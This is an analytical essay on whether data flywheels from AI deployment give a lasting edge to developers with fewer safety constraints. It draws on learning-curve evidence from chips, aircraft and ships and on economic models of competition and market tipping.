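# Deployment data flywheels: do they reward the AI developers with the fewest safety constraints?

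## How deployment could reward the least constrained developer

A deployment data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data that improve it, and the improvements bring more use. Many AI products work this way, at least in part. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that the chatbot improves by further training on their conversations, unless they opt out.

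In a data flywheel, users type requests, accept or reject the answers, correct mistakes and occasionally press a thumbs-up button. The developer keeps some of this data, discards what is useless or private, trains a new version, checks it against the old one and releases it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes nearly the same cycle for robots, in which the developer accepts a retrained system only after testing it under conditions absent from its training. Some developers run the cycle very quickly through online reinforcement learning, which means repeatedly updating a deployed model so that it does more of what its users' reactions reward. Developers can also run A/B tests on a deployed product, showing each user one of two versions at random and comparing the results.

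Safety constraints interfere with this. They are self-imposed or legal limits on when and to whom a developer releases a system, what the system may do, or which user data the developer may keep and train on. Of two rivals, the permissive developer is the one that accepts fewer of these constraints, and the other is the constrained developer. The same company can therefore be permissive compared with one rival and constrained compared with another.

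### The worry at full strength

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the most ambitious account of what deployment could teach a model in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that AI companies throw away their best data, because the most valuable information about a job appears only when a model does it: what goes on inside the organisations that use the model, what they use it for and which mistakes it makes. Nobody can recreate much of this in a data centre, because a court case or a new business takes months or years to reach an outcome and can't be rerun a thousand times to see which move mattered. Patel sketches a world at the end of 2027 in which models improve mainly from experience pooled across all their users, and only secondarily from training before release.

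If he is right, a developer that ships three months early, to everyone, with few refusals and permissive data terms, will collect experience that its rival cannot buy. As its product improves, it will draw away the rival's customers, leaving the rival with little new experience to learn from. By the time the rival finishes its safety work, it may have a safer product that hardly anyone uses and no way to catch up. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to relax its rules before it has lost anything.

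*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists data-feedback loops among the first-mover advantages that can push firms to deploy prematurely. In a talk summarised by Knowledge at Wharton in 2026, Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School tells investors to study how AI companies' flywheels work instead of judging the companies on current performance, which rivals easily copy.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened. The warning is about pauses in general, and the data flywheel is only one mechanism that could make it come true, though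 it would be an unusually durable one.

### Four links that must all hold

For the flywheel to reward the permissive developer, four things have to be true together:

1. The constraint reduces the developer's usable data.
2. More data still improve the product at the current margin.
3. The gain stays with the developer that gathered the data.
4. Permissiveness does not cost more deployment, through accidents, bans or lost trust, than it wins.

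How much a developer gains from deployment depends on how much of the data is usable. According to *Physical AI*, flywheels have worked best where a system can easily detect success. A robot arm can tell by itself whether it is holding an object, so every attempted grasp is labelled automatically. Where success is harder to judge, people or another model must supply the labels, and the labelling budget may then matter more than the number of users. Patel concedes a similar limit for language models. The online learning that companies have shipped so far learns one narrow thing from millions of users, such as which suggested code edits programmers accept. A person can learn a lot from a single working session, but it contains too little data to retrain a model. The strongest version of the worry therefore depends on methods that were still missing when he wrote.

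The argument weakens if models reach saturation, the point on a learning curve after which more data add little. Substitutes for user data also weaken it. In the most powerful flywheel Hosanagar describes, a model writes code, runs the tests and learns from the result, without any users. A constrained developer can do that with a product it has never released. Hosanagar also cites BloombergGPT, a model trained on Bloomberg's financial data, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on finance tasks at launch but lost its lead to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a year. He concludes that a one-time stock of data gives no lasting edge but that a continuous flow would. He may be right, but general progress in AI overcame the advantage of a large proprietary dataset in that case, and a flow of user data would have to improve a model faster than that progress to preserve its lead.

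A developer may not keep all the gains from its own experience from its rivals. The share it does keep is called appropriability, and the part of its learning that improves rivals' products is called spillover. Rivals can hire away its engineers, copy features that users evidently like, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that data loops may be weaker where the data are non-exclusive or learning saturates quickly.

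Permissiveness can also reduce the data a developer gets from deployment. An accident or a regulator can force a product off the market, where it gathers no data. In Choi and colleagues' model, an unsafe firm pays liability and exits, leaving a safe rival with the whole market. Even if the product stays on the market, users who distrust the company can refuse to let it train on their conversations.

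Even if one of these links breaks, a constrained developer can still lose revenue, staff or investors because of its caution. These would be ordinary competitive losses, which it could reverse with a better product. The flywheel is more alarming because it might make an early lead permanent.

### Limits on release, behaviour and data use

Each kind of constraint cuts a different flow of data, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supplies examples of them all.

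A developer that restricts who can use a model loses all the data that the excluded users would have contributed, on every subject. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months later the company released a public version, Fable 5, built on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 automatically routes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model.

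Anthropic had in effect replaced a limit on release with a limit on behaviour. It could now gather evidence from ordinary work, but not about how the strong model handles the blocked subjects. Users may still ask about those subjects, but they react to the weaker model's answer. The company set the safeguards conservatively at launch, so they also caught some legitimate scientific and security work. Outside the blocked subjects, the loss of evidence looks small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that, on a test of scientific research tasks, the public version of the November 2026 successors scored 74.6% and the restricted version 75.3%, with the safeguards accounting for the gap. This suggests that such work rarely triggers the safeguards, although the scores measure answers rather than training data.

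A limit on data use breaks the link between use and training without affecting the product or its users. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations by default, but it trains on data from business customers and API users only if they opt in. Heavy professional use may therefore add very little training data. Anthropic loosened its own limit in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets consumers allow the company to train on their chats. If they do, it keeps those chats for five years instead of 30 days. The change increased Anthropic's potential supply of data without making its release decisions bolder or more cautious.

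Developers adopt limits of this last kind mostly to protect privacy rather than safety, though both privacy and safety rules can deprive the loop of data. The two can also conflict, because a safety rule may require keeping more data. In 2026 Anthropic began to require that business customers of its most capable models let it store their prompts and answers for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company expected the rule to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI instead announced a system that is supposed to spot misuse without retaining customers' data.

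Customers in finance, health care and law struggled with the rule, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic began allowing eligible customers zero retention while it prepared a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed 30 days as the default for the models released in November. Competition for customers who wanted privacy changed this safety rule, and the data flywheel played no part. Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

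### From a data lead to a cost lead

A learning curve is the relation between accumulated experience or data and cost, error or quality. The classic form goes back to the engineer Theodore Wright, who described the falling cost of aeroplanes in 1936:

cost = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets the steepness. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever N was to begin with. Hence the conversion that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) and most other work on the subject use:

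gain per doubling = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright's aeroplanes had a gain per doubling of 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses as its example. This means 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The unit cost falls by a fifth from the 100th aeroplane to the 200th, and also from the 10,000th to the 20,000th.

On such a curve the ratio between two developers' data determines the lead, and the absolute difference does not matter. This allows some rough sizing of constraints. With a gain per doubling of 20%, a behaviour rule that removes 5% of a developer's data raises its cost by less than 2%. A release rule that admits only one user in ten more than doubles it. (The 5% figure flatters the behaviour rule somewhat. The missing data all concern the blocked subjects, where the product may hardly improve at all.)

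If safety constraints delay a developer's release but both developers then gather data at the same steady rate, the delayed developer's disadvantage shrinks over time. Suppose the permissive developer starts three months earlier. After three months on the market, the constrained developer has half as much data as its rival, whose cost is 20% lower. After two years, it has 24 months of data against 27, and the cost gap is under 4%. The lead fades faster if old data lose their value as users' questions change, an effect that *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes in its account of the flywheel. For the lead to last, the early advantage has to attract so many extra users that the ratio of the permissive developer's data to its rival's doesn't fall toward one, which is a much stronger condition than data being useful.

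### What an error floor does to the lead

The machine-learning counterpart has one more term:

error = floor + c × N^(−β)

N is now the quantity of training data, c is a constant and β is the steepness. The floor is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, for instance because the task is partly unpredictable. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) describe how error stays near the level of guessing when data are scarce, falls steadily over a long range as data increase, then flattens towards the floor.

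In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured β by training models on larger and larger subsets of the same datasets, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found values between about 0.07 and 0.35, which mean that each doubling of the data cuts error by 5% to 22%. For large language models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) compares estimates from 0.14 to about one third, or cuts of 9% to 21%. None of these figures comes from users' reactions to a deployed product, for which the curve could be steeper or flatter. If the fitted curve includes a floor below which error cannot fall, the percentage applies only to the part of the error above that floor.

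Because of that qualification, a data lead can matter less as both developers collect more data. Suppose the floor is a 5% error rate and each doubling of data removes 20% of the errors above it. If the constrained developer starts with an error rate of 10%, the permissive developer, with twice the data, starts at 9%. After ten more doublings, or about a thousand times as much data each, their error rates are 5.54% and 5.43%. The permissive developer still has twice as much data, but hardly any user could tell the products apart. Without a floor, its error rate would still be 20% lower than its rival's.

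Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give a good reason not to dismiss small gains near a ceiling. Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks before the first error from 99 to 999. For a system that must perform long chains of steps, this could determine whether it is a viable product. However, the point holds only where the floor on the error rate is close to zero, and a gain of that size requires much more data. If each doubling of data cuts errors by 20%, a tenfold cut takes nearly 1,300 times the data. Twice the data raises the expected number of tasks before the first error only from 99 to 124.

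The error floor can also move when it comes from the model rather than the task. Hestness and colleagues found that error levels off when a model of fixed size runs out of capacity. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion theoretically, finding that additional data bring negligible returns when model size is the bottleneck. A developer in that position needs a bigger model more than it needs users. A developer with ample computing power and too little data has more to fear from a shortage of users. Training repeatedly on the same material helps less with each pass and eventually hits a ceiling, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so a constrained developer cannot fully make up for missing users by reusing the data it has.

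Estimates of steepness are also somewhat suspect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the relation between model size and error for six language models with and without an error floor, and the exponent differed by a factor of nearly two between the fits.

### Two developers and a leak

This example uses the simple cost curve again, with a 20% gain per doubling and no floor. The permissive developer has 2 units of data and the constrained developer has 1. A developer with exactly 1 unit has a cost of 1.00 by definition. Spillover is how much each developer learns from a unit of its rival's data, as a fraction of what it learns from a unit of its own.

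| Learning from a rival's unit | Effective data, permissive | Effective data, constrained | Cost, permissive | Cost, constrained | Permissive developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 20% |
| A third as much | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.76 | 0.85 | about 10% |
| Just as much | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |

In the middle row, the permissive developer adds a third of its rival's one unit, and the constrained developer adds a third of its rival's two. Both have lower costs than they would alone, but the constrained developer gains more because it has more to learn from. Economists have estimated a leak of roughly one third for semiconductor makers. If each doubling cut costs by 10%, the same leak would leave the permissive developer with a lead of only 5%.

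Spillover matters even more once the flywheel begins to widen the gap in data. Suppose the permissive developer's lead keeps winning it customers until it has 100 times as much data as its rival. Without spillover, its cost is then 77% lower, and the cost gap keeps widening as the ratio grows. With spillover of a third, the constrained developer gains a third of whatever the leader learns, so the leader can never have more than three times as much effective data, and its cost advantage can't exceed about 30%. That may still be enough to drive the constrained developer out of business, and the cap protects it only while it can afford to stay in the market and keep learning.

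## Chips, aircraft and ships: measured learning curves

Economists measured learning curves in factories long before anyone sold an AI product. They estimated how steep the curves were and what happened to the learning when rivals picked it up or workers left.

The study of learning curves began with aeroplanes. *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of airliner production, recounts that Wright noticed labour, materials and overheads per aeroplane all falling as a manufacturer built more of them. His 20% gain per doubling of the number built became a rule of thumb among engineers. But when the economist Armen Alchian fitted similar curves to 22 types of military aircraft from the Second World War, their steepness varied from type to type.

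Wright's relation described the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis from the 1960s. Later economists mostly use the cost of the latest unit. The difference matters little here, because if the average falls by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the cost of the latest aeroplane also falls by 20%, staying about a third below the average.

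He also avoided calling his result a learning curve and proposed three different explanations for it, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. His caution was justified, since much of the later research examines how much of the fall in costs, if any, reflects learning.

### Memory chips and the leak between firms

The most useful estimates of who keeps the gains from learning come from memory chips. Chipmaking is a good place to look for learning because up to 90% of a factory's early output of a new chip may be faulty. Engineers study the failures and adjust the process, and the failure rate can eventually drop below 10%.

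*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. The accepted figure at the time was a 28% gain per doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a Commerce Department study that had only compared average prices with total output.

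Chipmakers do not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses its output knowing that extra chips push down the market price, which hurts a big seller more than a small one. This gives

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

where 1.8 means that a 1% price cut raises total sales by 1.8%. A firm with 18% of the market must then have costs 10% below the price. (Cost here is the cost of one more chip, less the value of whatever making it teaches the firm for later.) They then let each firm's cost fall with its experience, defined as

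experience = own output + α × other domestic output + γ × foreign output

Firms learn only from making their own chips if α and γ are both zero, and learn as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own if both are one.

The gain per doubling ranged from 14% to 29% and averaged 20%, the same as Wright's. The averages for α and γ were 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned a little under a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. But the rest of the world had usually produced more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that firms learned more in total from other firms than from their own production.

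This greatly affects how much a constraint raises a firm's costs. If a rule halves the output of a firm that makes a tenth of the world's chips, while its rivals' output stays the same, then with a 20% gain per doubling and no leak, the firm's costs are 25% higher than without the rule. With a leak of 0.3, its effective experience falls only from 37 units to 32, and its costs are under 5% higher. A constrained firm loses much less when it can learn from many rivals than when it faces only one.

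Irwin and Klenow's estimates are less certain than the averages suggest. "About a third" is a reasonable summary of the leak, but the margin on either side is wide. The leak shrinks to about a fifth if demand responds less strongly to price than they assumed, and grows to between 0.35 and 0.40 if demand responds more strongly. Their most general method could not determine the size of the leak. If the general model is the right one, the simpler method they relied on overstates the leak and understates the steepness of the learning curve. Allowing costs to fall with time as well as with experience barely changed the average gain per doubling, which came to 18%, but the estimates for individual generations then ranged from 1% to 32%.

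### Whether a country can keep what its firms learn

American officials in the 1980s worried about a national version of the flywheel. They argued that Japan's government had helped its chipmakers grow, and that their greater output would move them down the learning curve until American firms could no longer catch up. This could happen only if knowledge spread among Japanese firms but not to foreign ones.

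Irwin and Klenow found no sign of this. For every chip type they examined, they rejected the hypothesis that learning spread only within countries. For most, they could also rule out all but a small difference between domestic and foreign spillovers, and for the rest they had too little data to tell. Japanese firms learned no faster than others from the same amount of experience. For six of the eight chip types (counting two versions of one generation separately), they also rejected the popular complaint that Japanese firms learned from American firms while American firms learned nothing from them. A government that subsidises its own chipmakers therefore also helps their foreign competitors learn.

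A state that hoped to turn looser rules into a lasting national lead would run into the same problem, provided that knowledge crosses borders as easily as it did then. That condition matters, because American firms had licensed technology to Japanese ones for decades, the two countries were allies, and companies invested in each other's markets. Irwin and Klenow could not establish how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have carried it when they changed jobs or talked to each other. Partners in joint ventures did not seem to learn more from each other than from unconnected firms, although that estimate was imprecise. If hiring was the main channel, a government that kept its engineers at home could prevent much of the spread.

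Chipmakers have also faced a legal limit on output. A 1986 agreement with the United States required Japan's government to encourage its chipmakers to produce less. The firms behaved as though their costs had risen by about a quarter for two generations of chip already in mid-life, and by about 6% for a generation just entering production. These figures indicate how sharply the firms held back production, but do not isolate the learning they lost as a result.

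Even a lead that no rival matched did not last, because experience with one chip rarely carried over to the next. It carried over to a meaningful extent in only two of the seven generations. Seven firms that had never made memory chips entered the market for 64K chips, while five firms left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so the lead a firm gained by selling more of the current chip was valuable but brief.

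### How a learning curve can appear without learning

A plot of cost against accumulated output usually overstates how much experience lowered costs. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives two reasons. Falling prices attract more buyers, so lower costs increase output as well as resulting from it. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a firm's own production, such as better materials from another industry. Controlling for a steady trend over time often doesn't correct the estimate, because when output grows exponentially, accumulated experience grows so smoothly that it is hard to distinguish statistically from the time trend.

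The economist William Nordhaus worked out the size of the error for a simple case:

measured steepness = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Here b is the true steepness of learning, a is the rate at which costs would fall without learning, d is the rate at which demand grows for outside reasons, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose there is no learning, so b is zero, and that costs fall by 5% a year because of outside progress, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. The measured steepness is then 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. This corresponds to a gain per doubling of 21%, so an analyst would find Wright's curve even though nobody had learned anything from production.

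During the Second World War, battlefield needs determined how much the United States produced and price mattered little, so lower costs are unlikely to explain higher output. Production also rose and fell abruptly, which makes the effect of experience easier to distinguish from the effect of time. Ford's M-20 armoured car reached its peak output of 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed per vehicle kept falling.

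Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records. The table shows their main estimates, converted to gains per doubling, before and after they accounted for the fall in costs due to time alone.

| Wartime records | Gain per doubling, ignoring time | Gain per doubling, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
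| Unit costs, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, finds that experience and outside progress contributed in "roughly similar proportions". Experience does matter, but a simple learning curve also credits it with a good deal of progress that would have happened anyway. A constrained producer may still share in the progress that comes with time, although the data cannot show how much of it would reach a firm that had stopped producing altogether.

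The low figures for total cost deserve more attention than they usually get. The classic 20% figure comes largely from labour hours in aircraft factories, where progress was unusually fast and new machinery may have replaced some of the labour. Across all military goods, the gain was nearer 4%. At that rate, a firm with ten times its rival's experience would have costs only about 12% lower. The contract-price estimate is the weakest of the three, because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch follow its own time trend, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original figure.

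### What else was improving in the shipyards

Like the passage of time, unmeasured investment can make learning look more important than it was. American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and the hours needed for each ship fell steeply. A 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed this to learning by workers and their organisations, and the case became a standard example. In 2001 Peter Thompson re-examined it with better records of the yards' equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier work had greatly overestimated the learning, and that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from additional capital.

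The same problem arises with AI developers. If a company gains users while also buying more computing power, its users will appear to have made the model better. To measure the users' contribution, researchers have to hold computing power constant, just as Thompson had to account for the yards' equipment.

Two other wartime studies suggest that the management of each site affected how fast it improved. The rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard, which suggests that some managers got much more out of their experience than others. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped improving once production slowed, and rejected accumulated output as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their larger collection of products.

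Firms also learn little from production unless they make an effort to. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve in chipmaking resulted from deliberate efforts to raise yields rather than automatically from volume. Lafond and colleagues review research on the chemical industry that found the closest link between experience and cost in products for which firms had run specific research projects on the production process. A constrained firm that studies its failures carefully could therefore learn more per unit than a permissive one that just produces a lot, and its disadvantage would be smaller than the difference in output implies.

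Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) studied learning in much finer detail, at a single car plant. They estimated how labour productivity and defect rates changed with experience, and documented how workers on one shift passed on what they had learned to those on another. Their results also show how easily such estimates can go wrong, even with good records. According to Lafond and colleagues, the estimated effects of experience and time on defects had opposite signs in the plant's weekly data, but not in the larger set of daily data.

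### Forgetting

The record of the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner, suggests that a plane built ten years ago is worth less as experience than one built last month, though Wright's formula counts them equally. Benkard obtained the labour hours for all 250 TriStars that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell in the usual way until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first took. They then rose and never returned to that low.

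Demand for airliners was erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard looked for ordinary explanations. A strike in 1977 came when production was already very low and did not account for the pattern. Nor had Lockheed simply kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, since the hours per plane peaked after output had recovered. What did fit was a model in which experience decays:

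experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

At this rate, a firm keeps 61% of its experience after a year. The main reason for the loss seems to be that Lockheed's experience was held by its workers. Layoffs dispersed them, and when the company hired again, union seniority rules let existing employees move up into vacancies, so filling one job could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Some tasks were also so rare that workers themselves may have forgotten how to do them.

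Changing the product also raised costs. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a TriStar with a shorter fuselage, built on the same line as the older models. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with those for the older models. Industry executives told him that even disruptions meant to improve efficiency could reduce productivity by upsetting routines. A design change made for safety would presumably have the same effect.

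Forgetting sets back a constrained firm that pauses production, but it also erodes the head start of rivals that began earlier. When Benkard's estimates allow for forgetting, each doubling of retained experience reduces labour per plane by 35% to 40%, more than when they ignore it. A firm that stopped production for a year would therefore need over a third more labour per plane when it resumed. However, a firm building planes at a steady rate can never accumulate more than 25 months' worth of experience, because at that point it loses as much each month as it gains. Two firms that build at the same steady rate therefore end up with the same experience, whichever started first.

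It is unclear how common such forgetting is. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that wartime shipyards lost experience even faster than Lockheed later did. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the US National Archives and accounted for changes in the mix of ships. His estimates were much smaller and "may well be zero". The wartime yards had a long run of similar ships to build, whereas Lockheed was making a few highly complicated aircraft with a changing workforce. Benkard's model implies a loss of 39% a year, which is probably near the high end for manufacturers.

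### What carries over to AI

Of the findings in this record, forgetting applies least to AI developers. Their experience is stored largely in data and in model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and neither decays when a company stops selling. A developer that withdraws a model for a year misses a year of new data, but it keeps its old data and can bring back exactly the same model. Its engineers may leave in the meantime. Further training can also damage a model's existing skills, but the developer can return to a saved copy. A safety pause should therefore set a developer back less than a production slump set back Lockheed.

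The permissive developer benefits from the same permanence. Unlike a TriStar manufacturer, it will not lose its head start through forgetting, though that head start still shrinks in relative terms as both developers gather more data.

Copying also makes learning inside an AI company more efficient than in a factory. Hatch and Mowery found that chipmakers lost some of their knowledge when they moved a new process away from the site where they had developed it. An improved model works identically on every server, so a correction prompted by one group of users can reach all the others in the next update. This makes the developer's own experience more valuable. But a rival who obtained the weights would get all of that learning at once, whereas a chipmaker could get only part of a competitor's knowledge by hiring a few of its engineers. The leak of one third is therefore a poor guide to AI,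 because user data kept on a company's servers may leak much less than factory practice, while a copied model may leak much more.

Chips are still a closer comparison than aircraft, because chipmakers learn by examining faulty output and adjusting the process, much as developers do with a model's mistakes. The comparison is weaker across generations, because a chipmaker's experience with one chip was mostly useless for the next, whereas developers can train a new model on old conversations. Complaints in those conversations about errors the new model no longer makes are worth little. But some conversations show what people are trying to do and what they count as a good answer, and a lead in that kind of data could outlast the model used to collect it.

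## Economic models of rivals that learn from use

Learning curves measure how much a firm gains from experience, but not how its rivals respond. Rivals can cut prices to win customers back, improve their products by other means, pool their data or give up. Economists have modelled these responses since the early 1980s and have reached opposite conclusions about whether a small lead grows. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether learning eventually stops and whether the trailing firm keeps any customers until then.

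### Selling cheaply in order to learn

Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) models competition between firms with learning curves. Such a firm has a reason to sell cheaply at first, because every sale lowers the cost of later ones. 李's *学習効果と動態的市場競争* ("Learning effects and dynamic market competition") restates Spence's result for a monopolist that can foresee its demand and costs and values future profit as highly as present profit. In every period, the monopolist sets its price so that the revenue from one more sale equals the unit cost it will have reached at the end of its planning horizon.

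This makes sense because a unit's cost depends on how many units the firm has already made, not on when it makes it. An extra sale today moves every later sale one place down the cost curve, so it adds only the cost of one more unit at the end of the sequence, where costs are lowest. If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output and the first unit costs $100, the thousandth costs about $11. A firm that expects to sell a thousand units should price even the first as if it cost $11.

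If a safety constraint halves the number of units the firm expects to sell, the relevant cost is that of the 500th unit, about $13.50. The constrained firm should therefore charge more than its rival from the first day, before it has lost any learning, and it will lose customers as a result. The effect is weaker for firms that care less about future profits, since they price closer to today's cost. Spillovers also weaken it, because a firm has less reason to sell at a loss if its rivals learn from its sales too.

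### Whether the leader wins the next sale

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two competing firms that learn in this way. The firms sell different versions of a product to one buyer after another, without knowing which version the next buyer will prefer. Cabral and Riordan distinguish two ways in which a lead can reinforce itself:

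- Increasing dominance means that the firm in the lead is more likely than its rival to win the next sale.
- Increasing increasing dominance means that the leader's chance of winning the next sale rises as its lead grows.

Neither kind of dominance is automatic. The leader has lower costs and can afford to charge less. But if the leader has almost finished learning while the laggard is still on the steep part of its curve, the laggard may gain more from a sale and so be willing to sell at a bigger loss. Cabral and Riordan prove that both kinds of dominance occur if the firms are sufficiently impatient or sufficiently patient. Impatient firms price mostly on today's costs, which favours the leader. Cabral and Riordan also construct cases, with learning complete after only two sales, in which neither kind occurs.

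In their basic model, the lead is temporary even under "increasing increasing dominance". Costs stop falling after a certain number of sales, and buyers' tastes vary so widely that the laggard always has some chance of making the next sale. The laggard therefore eventually reaches the lowest cost too, and from then on the two firms share the market equally.

This changes when Cabral and Riordan add fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. The leader then has a reason to price low enough to drive its rival out before the rival catches up. Frontier AI developers have very large fixed costs in computing power and staff, so the version of the model that allows exit seems closer to their situation.

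However, the leader may not profit much from its dominance. Cabral and Riordan show that where increasing increasing dominance holds, the firms would make more money if there were no learning curve, although society is better off with one. The firms compete so hard for the sales they learn from that their customers get the benefit.

### Markets that tip through data

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much more alarming result by removing the bottom of the curve. In their model, two firms take turns to invest in quality. Their services are free to users, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its share of them, for instance from advertising. The shares depend on the gap in quality:

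share of firm 1 = (1 + quality of firm 1 − quality of firm 2) / 2

A lead of one unit therefore captures everyone. The cost of raising quality by an amount x is

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − share)

where γ is the general difficulty of innovation, α is the importance of user data, and the share is the firm's own share in the previous period. If α is 0.5, a small improvement costs 0.2 per unit of quality for a firm with 60% of users and 0.3 for a rival with 40%. The leader can afford to improve more, which wins it more users and makes its next improvement cheaper still.

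One firm eventually captures the market from almost any starting gap, and the weaker firm never regains more than a negligible share. Economists call this tipping. Innovation then slows or stops, because the loser knows the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader can therefore stop investing too and keep its data in reserve to deter a comeback.

This is the flywheel worry in its purest form, and it depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit and some users always preferred the weaker firm, the laggard would catch up, as it does in Cabral and Riordan's model. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model also leaves out substitutes for user data, such as coding tasks that a computer can check. But it leaves out the leader's data from before the previous period too, and including that data would presumably strengthen the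 leader's position.

Prüfer and Schottmüller are more convincing about why hiring spreads less of this advantage than it does in manufacturing. A search company that hires its rival's programmers does not get the rival's records of what users clicked on. If the firms share those records, both face the same cost of innovation and the mechanism behind tipping disappears.

They also show that a firm can use data from one market to take over another where the same data are useful. A developer could therefore build a lead in markets with loose rules and use it in markets with strict ones.

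### Learning across users and within one user

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, allow the laggard to fight back by cutting its price. An incumbent and an entrant compete over an unlimited number of periods, and in each period all consumers choose the firm that offers the better combination of quality and price. Each product has a fixed quality plus a learned quality, which rises with the number of periods in which the firm has won the market. Their condition for winning amounts to comparing one number for each firm:

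strength = fixed quality + (1 − δ) × (L₀ + δL₁ + δ²L₂ + …)

L₀ is the firm's learned quality now, L₁ is what it would be after one more period of sales, and so on. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when firms are more patient. The firm with the greater strength wins this period and every later one.

Suppose the fixed qualities are equal and the incumbent has a learned quality of 10, with nothing left to learn. The entrant starts at 0 and would gain 5 per period, up to 15. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's strength is 12.2 against the incumbent's 10, so it takes the whole market from the start by selling its inferior product at a very low price. If δ is 0.5, its strength is 4.4 and it loses. If its learning stopped at 10, the entrant would lose however patient the firms were.

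A constrained developer can therefore overtake a rival that has more data, but it needs a higher ceiling or a better initial product, and enough money to sell at a loss until it catches up. Hagiu and Wright also consider S-shaped learning curves, on which data do little until a firm has gathered a minimum amount. A constraint that kept a developer below that minimum would hurt it far more than the same proportional cut in data after it had passed the minimum.

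This comeback depends on prices. If both products had to be free, consumers would compare only their current quality, and the entrant in the example would lose even with δ at 0.9. Chatbots fall somewhere in between because their developers give away basic versions but can still attract heavy users with discounts or generous limits.

This section has so far assumed that each user's data improve the product for everyone, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. In within-user learning, a product improves for each person only through that person's own use, as when a smart thermostat learns a household's preferences. This makes existing customers reluctant to leave but gives nobody else a reason to join. Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins under either kind of learning, but that it earns less under within-user learning because each customer has an interest in keeping the losing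 firm strong, which forces the winner to offer a better price.

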